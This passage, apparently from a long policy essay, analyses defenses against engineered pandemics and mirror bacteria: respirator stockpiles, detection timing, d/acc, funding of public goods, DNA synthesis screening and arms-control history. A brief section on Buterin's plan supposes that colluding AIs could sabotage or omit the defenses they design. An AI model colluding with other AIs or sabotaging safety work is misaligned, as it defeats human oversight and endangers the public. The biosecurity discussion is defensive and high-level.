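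However, these figures assume that the masks fit and that people keep them on. In another RAND report, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) note that half-face masks of this kind average a protection factor of roughly 100 to 1,000 in simulated work. US regulators credit them with only 10, to allow for the people whose masks work worst. The table applies the measles estimate to two workers who share a room.

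| How both workers use their masks | Reduction in exposure | Contact time per infection |
|---|---|---|
| no masks | none | 4 minutes |
| always on, factor of 10 | 100-fold | 7 hours |
| always on, factor of 100 | 10,000-fold | 28 days |
| factor of 100, each off 5% of the time at random | 280-fold | 19 hours |
| factor of 100, both off during the same 5% of the time | 20-fold | 80 minutes |

People who take their masks off together for three minutes an hour lose nearly all the benefit of wearing them, so where they eat lunch may matter more than how well their masks filter. Patel and colleagues assume that workers never unmask indoors and that they eat outside or at home.

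Most people would probably not be that careful about an ordinary disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out free masks and promoted them heavily in about 300 villages in Bangladesh. The share of people who wore a mask properly rose from 13 percent to 42 percent. The plan's supporters reply that people would try much harder if infection meant certain death. That seems likely once people have seen others die, but masks do the most good before then, and fear doesn't improve a mask's fit.

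The plan's cost estimate is also optimistic. Buying thirty million respirators for less than $500 million would require a price below $17 each, but current prices, by the plan's own figures, are $20 to $80. At $50 each, they would cost $1.5 billion. Some overseas manufacturers say they can make them for less than $5, so a large order might meet the target. Workers would also have to get the respirators within 24 hours, and delivering them that fast may cost far more than storing them in a few warehouses.

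Even $1.5 billion is a small sum for a rich country, but the US government bought only about 2.7 million of these masks in 2023 and 2024, and it relies mainly on disposable ones. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, estimates that the national stockpile held about 540 million disposable masks in 2022 and that there are about 50 million essential workers. If each worker used one mask a day, the stockpile would run out in under 11 days. An elastomeric respirator can last six months on one set of filters, at least where there is little dust.

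### How much time detection buys

Stockpiled masks protect no one until people know there is an outbreak. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized it in the 1980s, because infected people usually stay fairly well for eight to ten years. An airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before many people fell ill.

The plan aims to detect any new pathogen before it has infected more than 0.1 percent of the world's population. If cases double every three days, going from 0.1 percent to 50 percent takes about nine doublings, or 27 days. Epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, which raises the estimate to about 30 days.

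Better detection adds little time to respond. Finding the disease when a tenth as many people have it gives only ten more days, because cases grow tenfold in that time. Even if somebody noticed the first case, half of the world could have the disease about 96 days later. An early warning is therefore useful mainly if masks and air cleaners are ready when it comes.

The warning system would also have to be large. To detect a "silent" pathogen, which spreads widely before people have symptoms, Patel and colleagues recommend sequencing genetic material in wastewater from ten major international airports and in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Each day, machines would have to read 145 billion short pieces of genetic code from the wastewater and 16 million longer pieces from the swabs, because a new pathogen would make up only a tiny fraction of the genetic material in a sample. Many poorer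 places have no central sewers, so they would have to rely more on swabs.

Officials would then have to persuade healthy people to change their lives because of a genetic sequence that nobody recognizes. If they hesitated for ten days, the share of people infected would rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

### Surviving until there is a vaccine

Patel and colleagues also examine a "fast" pathogen, which spreads through the air from person to person and kills everyone it infects. They are not sure such a pathogen is possible, but they reason that defenses that work against it would also work against milder ones. They aim to keep at least half of America's vital workers healthy, the people who maintain essentials such as power, water, food and transport. They estimate that there are about 16 million of these workers, and they admit that the 50 percent threshold is arbitrary.

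Everyone else stays at home in this scenario. Even so, Patel and colleagues assume that cases double every 3.43 days, an estimate for the Chinese province of Hubei after its lockdowns began in January 2020. Starting from one infection, half of the vital workers would have caught the disease after

3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days.

A vaccine would arrive 130 days after the first death, even if scientists met the US government's ambitious target of developing one in 100 days and factories supplied everyone within another 30.

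To hold out for 130 days, defenders would have to cut the outbreak's growth rate by about 40 percent, lengthening the doubling time from 3.43 days to about 5.7. That is much easier than preventing every infection. They would need a larger cut if the outbreak began with many cases or went unnoticed for several weeks.

Patel and colleagues combine masks with cleaner air. In their model, the amount of pathogen a worker breathes in is

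dose = K/(P_in × P_out × λ)

where P_in is the protection factor of the worker's mask, P_out is the protection factor of an infected colleague's mask for the air he breathes out, and λ is the rate at which ventilation, filters and natural decay remove the pathogen from the air. K stands for everything else, such as how crowded the room is and how long the worker stays. Doubling λ halves the dose, while raising both masks from a factor of 10 to 100 cuts it to a hundredth. But air cleaning also works on people who have taken their masks off or never got one. Patel and colleagues recommend air cleaning equal to 2.5 air changes an hour in every vital workplace, which would remove about 92 percent of the pathogen from the air in an hour.

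They conclude that such defenses are plausible, and their calculations support this. But they deliberately assume nearly perfect behavior, with the government acting immediately, the public obeying completely, and no vital worker staying home out of fear or to care for a sick child. Their closest real examples of such strict controls are China, New Zealand and Singapore during COVID-19. All three had governments that could compel people to comply, so the paper's argument supports strong defenses under an enforcer of last resort. Masks and filters would work just as well without one, but lockdowns might not.

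### When the pathogen is in the soil

The hardest of RAND's scenarios is a "saturating" pathogen, which multiplies and persists in the environment. The main example is mirror bacteria, which nobody is known to have made. Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth almost always uses the same one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them.

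In the worst case, mirror bacteria might spread around the world within months and survive in soil and dust. Masks would then protect people much less, because bacteria in dust would be filtered only by the mask of the person breathing them in, and not also by the mask of an infected person breathing them out. The 10,000-fold reduction would fall to 100-fold.

People would also need somewhere safe to take their masks off. An empty room is safe enough with an ordinary respiratory disease, but windblown dust can get into a house. Finland and Switzerland have built shelters for most or all of their people, but these would cover only about 0.2 percent of the world's population. The Four Pillars plan proposes a guide that would let ordinary people seal a building within two weeks and filter its air, partly with household materials. This would cut contamination by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.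 The plan's supporters call the idea speculative, and it needs testing on real houses.

Good shelters also help less if people have to leave them. Suppose someone works outside for eight hours a day in a mask that cuts her exposure 100-fold and spends the other 16 hours in a shelter that keeps out 99.9 percent of the bacteria. Her exposure is 1/250 of an unprotected person's. A shelter a hundred times better would reduce it only to about 1/300, because most of her exposure happens outside. Nobody knows whether either level would be enough.

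Patel and colleagues consider filtered shelters and full-body suits. For this scenario, they mainly advise building and testing prototypes and answering basic questions about how well the equipment works, so this defense is far from ready. Even people in perfect shelters would eventually need food, and mirror bacteria might also kill crops and livestock.

### How many people could make a dangerous pathogen?

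The danger also depends on how many people could carry out an attack. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but still failed with biological weapons, perhaps because laboratory work takes skills that people cannot learn from reading. AI might make those skills easier to learn.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance on tasks that modeled the process of making a virus. Seventy-seven could use the internet and leading AI models, with certain safety filters switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the other group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks.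 Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

With so few successes, Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group tended to get further through the tasks, though. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

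Models have also improved since the trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's records and found that the 2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that new trials could find a larger benefit. Although the trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, it is therefore weak evidence about current ones.

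Experts were already divided in 2025. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that AI could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. The trial suggests that most novices would have made little progress with that guidance. But biologists at the nonprofit SecureBio warn against relying on inexperience for protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

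*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their country while asking its AI, Claude, for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Hiding their country does not show that they planned an attack, since a researcher in a country where Claude is unavailable might do the same.

### Preventing attacks

AI companies can refuse dangerous requests, and firms that make DNA to order can screen what customers buy. Tools that anyone can download are harder to control. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed more than 1,100 AI tools for biology and closely examined 57 of the most advanced. They rated 13 as high priorities for reducing risk, and many of the riskiest tools were fully open source. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a RAND researcher's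 proposal to give only legitimate scientists access to the most easily misused data. Broader restrictions could slow vaccine research.

Such measures can work well while few people are capable of an attack. The earlier assumptions were that one capable person in a million tries each year and that a tenth of attempts succeed. On those assumptions, if 10,000 people are capable, safeguards that stop 90 percent of otherwise successful attacks cut the risk over 50 years from about 5 percent to 0.5 percent. With 10 million capable people, the risk is over 99 percent even with the same safeguards. If advanced biology becomes that widespread, prevention will probably fail eventually, even if it still stops most attacks.

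Good defenses could also discourage some attackers, an idea Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) call *Deterrence by Resilience*. A government or terrorist group has less reason to risk a biological attack if it expects masks and quick detection to contain the disease. But someone who would be satisfied with killing a few thousand people might attack anyway.

### Limiting deaths

Defenders do poorly by this measure if a disease is both fast and deadly. The Four Pillars' detection target is 0.1 percent of the world's population, so about 8 million people would have caught the disease by the time it was detected. If cases double every three days and it takes ten days to put masks and lockdowns in place, the number rises to about 80 million. If the disease killed everyone it infected, it would kill about as many people as the Second World War, even though the warning system and the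 response had both worked.

Most real diseases are far less deadly than this, and doctors might save some patients. But early deaths are hard to avoid, because masks and vaccines usually come too late for the first people infected. The best way to reduce those deaths is with protection that runs all the time, such as air cleaners in schools, trains and offices. They would work before anyone knew about the disease, and would also reduce colds and flu in ordinary years.

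Protection would also be uneven. Thirty million respirators would cover about 9 percent of Americans. Covering the same share of the world's population would take more than 700 million and cost about $12 billion, even at the plan's low price. Most countries have nothing close to that.

### Keeping civilization going

Eighty million deaths would be about 1 percent of the world's population, far below the 15 percent that Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilization. Once 0.1 percent of people had the disease, defenders would have about three weeks to stop its growth before 15 percent had caught it. Tens of millions of people could die even if defenders met that deadline.

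The economy is more fragile than this comparison suggests. As Patel and colleagues point out, farmers need fertilizer, fertilizer plants need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel has to travel by truck or pipeline. A shortage of workers at any stage could leave people hungry who never caught the disease. This is a good reason to give vital workers the first masks.

Islands also improve the odds of defending against an engineered disease. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and kept COVID-19 largely out until the second half of 2021. Fewer people died there in 2020 and 2021 than would have been expected without a pandemic. A few countries that kept a deadlier disease out could preserve much of the world's knowledge and industry, though they would have to manage without most imports.

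Defenders have a good chance of keeping civilization going through a disease that spreads only from person to person, if they prepare beforehand. Nobody has shown that they could do so against mirror bacteria, so preventing anyone from making these bacteria matters far more. This should be easier than preventing other biological attacks, at least for now. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning thought making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would take a major research effort, although AI could shorten that time. A small group could not yet do it alone, so for now it would be enough to persuade or compel a fairly small number of laboratories and funders not to make one.

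## Who would pay for defense, and who would take part, if no one could be compelled?

Air filters, respirators and wastewater tests cost money, and much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay. Vitalik Buterin thinks people can build enough of these defenses without giving any central body more power. He proposed this approach, called defensive acceleration (d/acc), in November 2023 and developed it in *d/acc* (2025).

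### Buterin's program

Buterin wants technologies that make attacks harder and that ordinary people can own, inspect or make. He would fight disease with cleaner indoor air, pocket devices that detect a virus in a single breath, and vaccines that any modern clinic could make from open instructions. He would counter hackers with software that comes with proofs and hardware that its owner can check. Solar panels and batteries would keep a town running when distant suppliers fail.

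In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, Buterin calls this arming the sheep with armor instead of hunting down the wolves. He guesses that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, instant tests that let infected people know to stay home 3-fold, and simple ways to strengthen immunity 1.5-fold. With the combined 18-fold cut, a person with measles would infect 0.8 others instead of about 15, and the disease would die out. But the 3-fold cut from testing depends on sick people staying home for the sake of others. If none of them did, each would infect 2.5 people and the epidemic would grow.

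He wants these defenses decentralized because central authorities can cause disasters too. He notes that government-funded research may have started the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. He also thinks free societies do best where defense is easy, and expects that where attacking is easy, people will fight until the strongest rules the rest.

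Buterin is not an anarchist, though, and would make users, providers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment it takes over. If a hacked laboratory robot helped to make a pathogen, its owner would have to pay, which would give owners a reason to secure their robots as long as courts could enforce payment.

If liability were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for dangerous AI. Industrial AI chips, but not laptops, would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The same permit would cover every chip, so nobody could quietly exempt an army.

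This would be an enforcer of last resort within its narrow domain. Any one of the three bodies could shut down the world's large AI computers by refusing to sign, and somebody would have to stop chipmakers from leaving out the lock. Buterin calls it a stopgap, since he expects whatever takes a supercomputer today to run on a laptop about five years later. His later proposals also involve some compulsion. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that he now wants to make the spread of technology mandatory, so that no government or company gets too far ahead.

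### Defenders who watch one another

Some defenses would have to stop attackers as well as protect their targets. Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* proposes "multipolar active shields", networks of sensors and robots that many parties would run together. The sensors would watch laboratories and workshops for dangerous work, but their recordings would stay encrypted unless they detected a warning sign that everyone had agreed on beforehand. A bomb-sniffing dog similarly reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a suitcase. After a warning, robots would stop the attack. Each party would also watch the others, and if one misused its part of the shield, the rest would together shut that part down.

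Suppose seven equally strong countries each run part of the shield. If one goes rogue, six remain to oppose it, but if four conspire, only three remain. The shield is therefore safe only while conspiracies stay small. No single country would control the shield, but to a biologist in any of the seven, the shield as a whole would still be an enforcer of last resort.

Foresight Institute fears that such a shield could amount to a permanent military takeover. The first country to finish its part might be able to disarm the others, which gives them a reason to attack before that country finishes. Foresight writes that it has "no simple answer to this problem".

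Foresight also hopes for voluntary restraint, as when biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. The pause held, but it involved fairly few laboratories, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding. Foresight suggests that if 99 percent of people follow voluntary controls, civilization can deal with the other 1 percent. That is reasonable for most accidents, but not for a disease that could spread around the world from one release.

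### Will the defenses come in time?

Buterin says the best objection to his 2023 essay concerned timing. If AI far more capable than people is only a few years away, there may be no time to refit buildings and rewrite software. People repaired the ozone layer and cleaned up city air only after years of visible damage, but a weapon that kills billions would leave no time to learn from the damage.

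Even a short delay in building defenses could be dangerous. If a million people can carry out a catastrophic attack, the rates assumed earlier imply about one successful attack every ten years. If good defenses arrive two years after those people gain the ability, the chance of a catastrophe before then is 18 percent. If they arrive ten years after, it is 63 percent. Slowing the spread of the dangerous ability would help as much as speeding up the defense, and Buterin agrees that slowing down superintelligent AI would be good.

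A reader commenting on LessWrong, under *vitalik s response to ai 2027*, points out that AIs would invent the new defenses in that scenario. If the best AIs were working together against people, they could leave out the defenses that mattered or design bad ones. Buterin's plan works only if some capable AIs stay outside any such alliance, which is why he wants several developers to keep pace with the leader. But the reader adds that even hundreds of companies might train similar AIs on similar data.

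Decentralized tools can also depend on centralized factories. *reply to vitalik on d acc* (2025) gives the example of solar panels, which a household can own but only a large organization can make. Masks had the same weakness in early 2020, when China made about half of the world's supply and many governments restricted exports. Towns have good reason to keep stockpiles, which can protect them from such shortages for a while.

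A defense may also encourage its owner to attack, as The Course Correct argued, but that is a much smaller worry with air filters than with missile defenses.

### What people buy and what they leave to others

Defenses differ in who gets the benefit, and therefore in how many people will pay for them without being made to.

| Defense | Who benefits | What happens if a few people opt out |
|---|---|---|
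| Respirators | mostly the wearer | the others stay protected |
| Vaccination | the vaccinated person and everyone nearby | little, until too many opt out |
| Detecting outbreaks | everyone | the others have to pay slightly more |
| Refusing dangerous DNA orders | everyone | attackers can go to the suppliers that opted out |

Markets can supply respirators, at least to people who can afford them and who foresee the danger. Investors can also profit from defenses that have paying customers. In its introduction to an interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours reported that Entrepreneur First, which helps found startups, had begun a program for defensive technology.

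Detection is harder to sell. Suppose a town of 10,000 people could monitor its sewage for new diseases for $200,000 a year, or $20 each. Suppose also that the monitor would spare each resident a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $100,000 loss, which makes it worth $100 a year to each of them. If one resident refuses to pay and the monitor becomes proportionally less effective, he saves $20 and loses a ten-thousandth of $100, or one cent. Every resident faces the same choice, so if they all think only of themselves, nobody pays and each is $80 a year worse off than if everyone had paid.

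Vaccination falls in between. If getting vaccinated costs a person $50 in time and discomfort and the disease would cost her $5,000, she gains from the vaccine only while her chance of infection is above 1 percent. As more of her neighbors get vaccinated, her risk falls below that, and she no longer has a reason to get vaccinated even though the disease hasn't died out. This is much less of a problem with a deadlier disease, because someone who values her life at $10 million would want the vaccine as long as her chance of a fatal infection was above 1 in 200,000.

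A DNA supplier has the weakest incentive. Suppose it fills 100,000 orders a year, and screening costs $5 an order and prevents $50 million of expected harm to the world. The supplier spends $500,000, and the world gains a hundred times that. But if the supplier has ten owners among 8 billion people, their share of the benefit is about six cents.

### Raising money without taxes

One remedy is an assurance contract, in which people pledge money and pay only if the pledges reach a target. Residents of the town could each pledge $20 on condition that all 10,000 do so. Nobody can then free-ride, but one resident can block the whole project by refusing. If the target is instead 8,000 pledges of $25, everyone can hope to be among the 2,000 who pay nothing. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses assurance contracts, mostly for products that backers will receive, but they can also fund public goods.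 In 2002, supporters of the 3D graphics program Blender met a target of €100,000 in seven weeks to buy it from its investors, and it has been free for everyone since. Assurance contracts suit a single purchase like this better than a sewage monitor that needs money every year.

Insurers can make protection a condition of coverage. From 1835, owners of New England textile mills formed mutual insurance companies that inspected members' mills and later pushed them to install sprinklers. Fires became less common and premiums fell. Insurers against computer crime now often require customers to log in with more than a password. These conditions work because the insurer pays when the customer's mill burns or its data disappear. When the harm falls on strangers, the insurer has no reason to require protection unless a court can make the customer compensate them.

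Philanthropy has paid for some excellent defenses. Small donations to the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later the March of Dimes, paid for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine and its huge 1954 trial. But American parents saw polio every summer and feared it for their own children. Raising money against a disease that doesn't exist yet is harder. Balvi, Buterin's fund for work on airborne disease, has supported vaccines, tests and research on clean air, but its money came from a cryptocurrency windfall, which isn't a dependable way to fund defense.

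Quadratic funding, which Buterin designed in 2018 with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, uses donations to decide how to divide a larger pool of money. A project that receives donations c₁, c₂, … is entitled to a total of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

If 100 people give $1 each, the pool adds $9,900, bringing the project's total to 100², or $10,000. If one person gives $100, the pool adds nothing. The formula favors projects that help many people a little, because free riding hurts those projects most. When the pool is too small, organizers scale the payments down. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used the formula to distribute tens of millions of dollars since 2019.

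It has clear weaknesses. One person with 100 fake accounts can collect the $9,900. Buterin adds that the rounds turn into popularity contests, in which visible apps do well and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. His newer mechanism, deep funding, asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to some result, then uses AI models that agree with the jurors to make the comparisons the jurors had no time for. This may well divide the money better, but somebody still has to provide it.

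At Buterin's suggestion, one Gitcoin round let people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated it. He concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to act against bad things than to support good ones. That is a serious problem for d/acc, because refusing a dangerous order means acting against someone.

### Friedman's hard problem

David Friedman called national defense "the hard problem" in *The Machinery of Freedom*, because it is a public good for a whole country. He considered assurance contracts, which would bind people only if everyone signed, but these become harder to arrange as the group grows. He also hoped for donations, pointing out that people leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again. He disliked taxes but "would rather pay them to Washington than to Moscow", so if these methods didn't raise enough money, he would keep the state for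 defense alone.

Nuclear deterrence looks like a cheap way to defend a stateless country, which would not have to match an invader's army if it could destroy a few of the invader's cities in return. A comment on *the technology of liberalism*, another LessWrong essay, makes the general argument that the strong can always hurt the weak, and that the weak are protected by their ability to hurt the strong back. If a small arsenal cost $10 billion a year, each American's share would be about $29.

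The price matters less than who would hold the missiles. If one protection agency owned them all, it could demand that its rivals pay for them, and they could not safely refuse. If ten agencies each had a few, an invader could seize a city whose agency had none, betting that the others would not risk their own clients' lives to defend it. Rothbard rejected nuclear weapons altogether, because nobody can use them without killing innocent people. Another market anarchist, the economist Jeffrey Rogers Hummel, argued that a stateless people would be hard to conquer anyway, since it has no government that could surrender for everyone. Continued resistance might wear down an occupying army, but it would not stop an enemy who only wanted to destroy the place. So Friedman's problem remains unsolved for nuclear weapons, because an arsenal that frightens foreign governments would also frighten people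 who live near its owner.

### Ostrom's commons

Elinor Ostrom found that people often solve free-rider problems without a ruler or a market. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that groups of about 50 to 15,000 people managed themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and anyone could check whether a villager complied by counting the cows.

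The groups that lasted tended to set clear boundaries, let members change the rules, settle disputes easily, and watch one another. They also used graduated sanctions, which start small and grow if the offender doesn't stop. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone cutting grass too early might ask only for some saké. Persistent offenders could lose access to the common land or even have to leave the village. A mild first penalty kept people willing to cooperate after a mistake or a hungry year, and showed them that somebody was watching.

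Nearly all of these groups lived under states, and Ostrom listed some government recognition among her conditions for success. Often this meant only that officials left a group alone. Some fishing communities in Nova Scotia had good rules, but Canadian officials badly weakened those rules by refusing to accept them. In other cases, the group relied on the state's power. Water users around Los Angeles negotiated limits on how much groundwater each could pump, then had a California court make the agreement binding and appoint someone to monitor it. Ostrom's cases show that people can write and police their own rules, but give much less evidence about whether those rules would survive if a powerful member decided to ignore them and no court could enforce them.

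Graduated sanctions also work only if the group can survive a first offense. A farmer who steals water deprives his neighbor of part of a crop, but a supplier that sends the wrong DNA to the wrong person might cause millions of deaths. A community that wanted to use Ostrom's methods would therefore have to catch and punish careless suppliers before any harm occurred, for example by placing test orders.

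### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can email a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. A careful supplier compares the order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. In 2009, several of the largest suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to do both. Nobody compelled them, and the consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

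Joining the consortium did not guarantee good screening. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them, including consortium members, shipped the fragments. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers voluntarily worked with the researchers on a fix, which caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

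*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets three goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and it should be hard to find out which suppliers might let an order through. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those recognize a dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then succeeds 28 percent of the time. If he needs five separate orders and a single alarm would expose him, his chance falls to about 0.2 percent. Incomplete coverage works only while the gaps stay secret, because an attacker who knows of one supplier that never screens can send it all five orders.

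Suppliers that skip screening also have lower costs. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy and acknowledged in its preamble that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy replaces a weaker framework from 2024 and takes full effect in October 2027. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers and their screening software. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university, which gives colleagues a reason to watch each other, much as Somali relatives do.

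| Order or machine | Will the US policy require screening? |
|---|---|
| DNA of 50 or more nucleotides (genetic letters), for a federally funded laboratory | yes |
| shorter DNA, for the same laboratory | no |
| any DNA, for a laboratory without federal money | no |
| new benchtop machine, for a federally funded laboratory | yes |
| benchtop machine already in use | no |

Benchtop machines print DNA inside the laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes American experts on gaps in the rules. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but don't have to. Esvelt warns that the limit of 50 nucleotides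 leaves a way around screening. Drew Endy of Stanford calls verified screening real progress, but says that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money for it.

The policy works through the government's buying power. A private foundation could set the same conditions for its grants, but no foundation funds nearly as much biology, and the government's money comes from taxes. As of December 2026, no US statute requires suppliers to screen orders from private buyers. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier. Major American suppliers have screened voluntarily for years and now endorse legislation that would compel their competitors to screen too, which is strong evidence that voluntary screening was not enough.

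Other governments are also moving from advice toward rules. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding requirements, which need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories. This is the most promising way to extend screening without a world enforcer, but it gives no leverage over suppliers with enough customers elsewhere.

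## How have states handled their worst weapons with no enforcer above them?

A DNA supplier outside American rules answers only to its own government, and nobody can compel that government to act. States have faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, which are much more dangerous than DNA. The world's nearly 200 states are the largest example of anarchy, with no enforcer above them. Nine of them have these weapons, yet no state has used one in war since August 1945.

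### What has restrained nuclear states

The main restraint is probably secure retaliation. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of a country's 1,000 warheads, the remaining 50 could still destroy 50 of the attacker's cities. An attack is unlikely to destroy that large a share, because missile submarines are so hard to find. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that guaranteed retaliation was the true source of peace in the Cold War.

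Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, work out when a war costs too much even for a state that is certain to win. In their model, two equal states dispute issues worth G a year, which they split evenly in peacetime. A winner gets all of G, and later also gets the loser's land, worth L a year. If c is the yearly cost of the war to the winner and δ is the discount factor, attacking never pays when

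c > G/2 + δL.

Suppose G is 20 percent of a state's yearly resources, L is 50 percent and δ is 0.9. The winner then has to lose more than 55 percent of its resources to the war, year after year. Few conventional wars do that much damage, but losing 50 cities might. Bressler and colleagues call this requirement the Pyrrhic victory condition.

Fear of retaliation is only part of why states have held back. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, though neither enemy could have replied in kind. Leaders worried about how other powers would react, and many came to see using the bomb as unthinkable.

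The small number of states with the bomb also helped. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build one and accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Their job is manageable because bomb material is scarce and easy to measure. The inspectors weigh, seal and film it, and treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. But the treaty binds only countries that stay in it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

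### Near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

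Somebody caught the error each time, but no procedure guaranteed that Arkhipov would be aboard that submarine or that Petrov would doubt his screen. This weakens the optimists' argument that the system worked.

The record doesn't show how much luck helped states avoid nuclear war. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, since the first Soviet test in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 3 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only 10 percent. At 1 percent a year the chance is 46 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 93 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but it fits a risk of 1 percent a year fairly well, and at that rate there is an even chance of nuclear war within 70 years.

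### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons, but nobody checks whether its members comply. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, credited the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. He also complained that it has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science.

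The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its secret weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. At its peak the program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the program's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the program existed in 1992.

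Inspectors would have a harder job with biology than with plutonium. The same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a missing gram of bacteria can become a tonne in 20 hours if it doubles every hour and has enough food. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

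The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But they have no army. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its government went on using chemical weapons. When international investigators blamed Syria, Russia used its Security Council veto to end their mandate. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018.

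| Weapons | Inspectors | Serious violation | What other states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | yes | North Korea's bomb | imposed sanctions |
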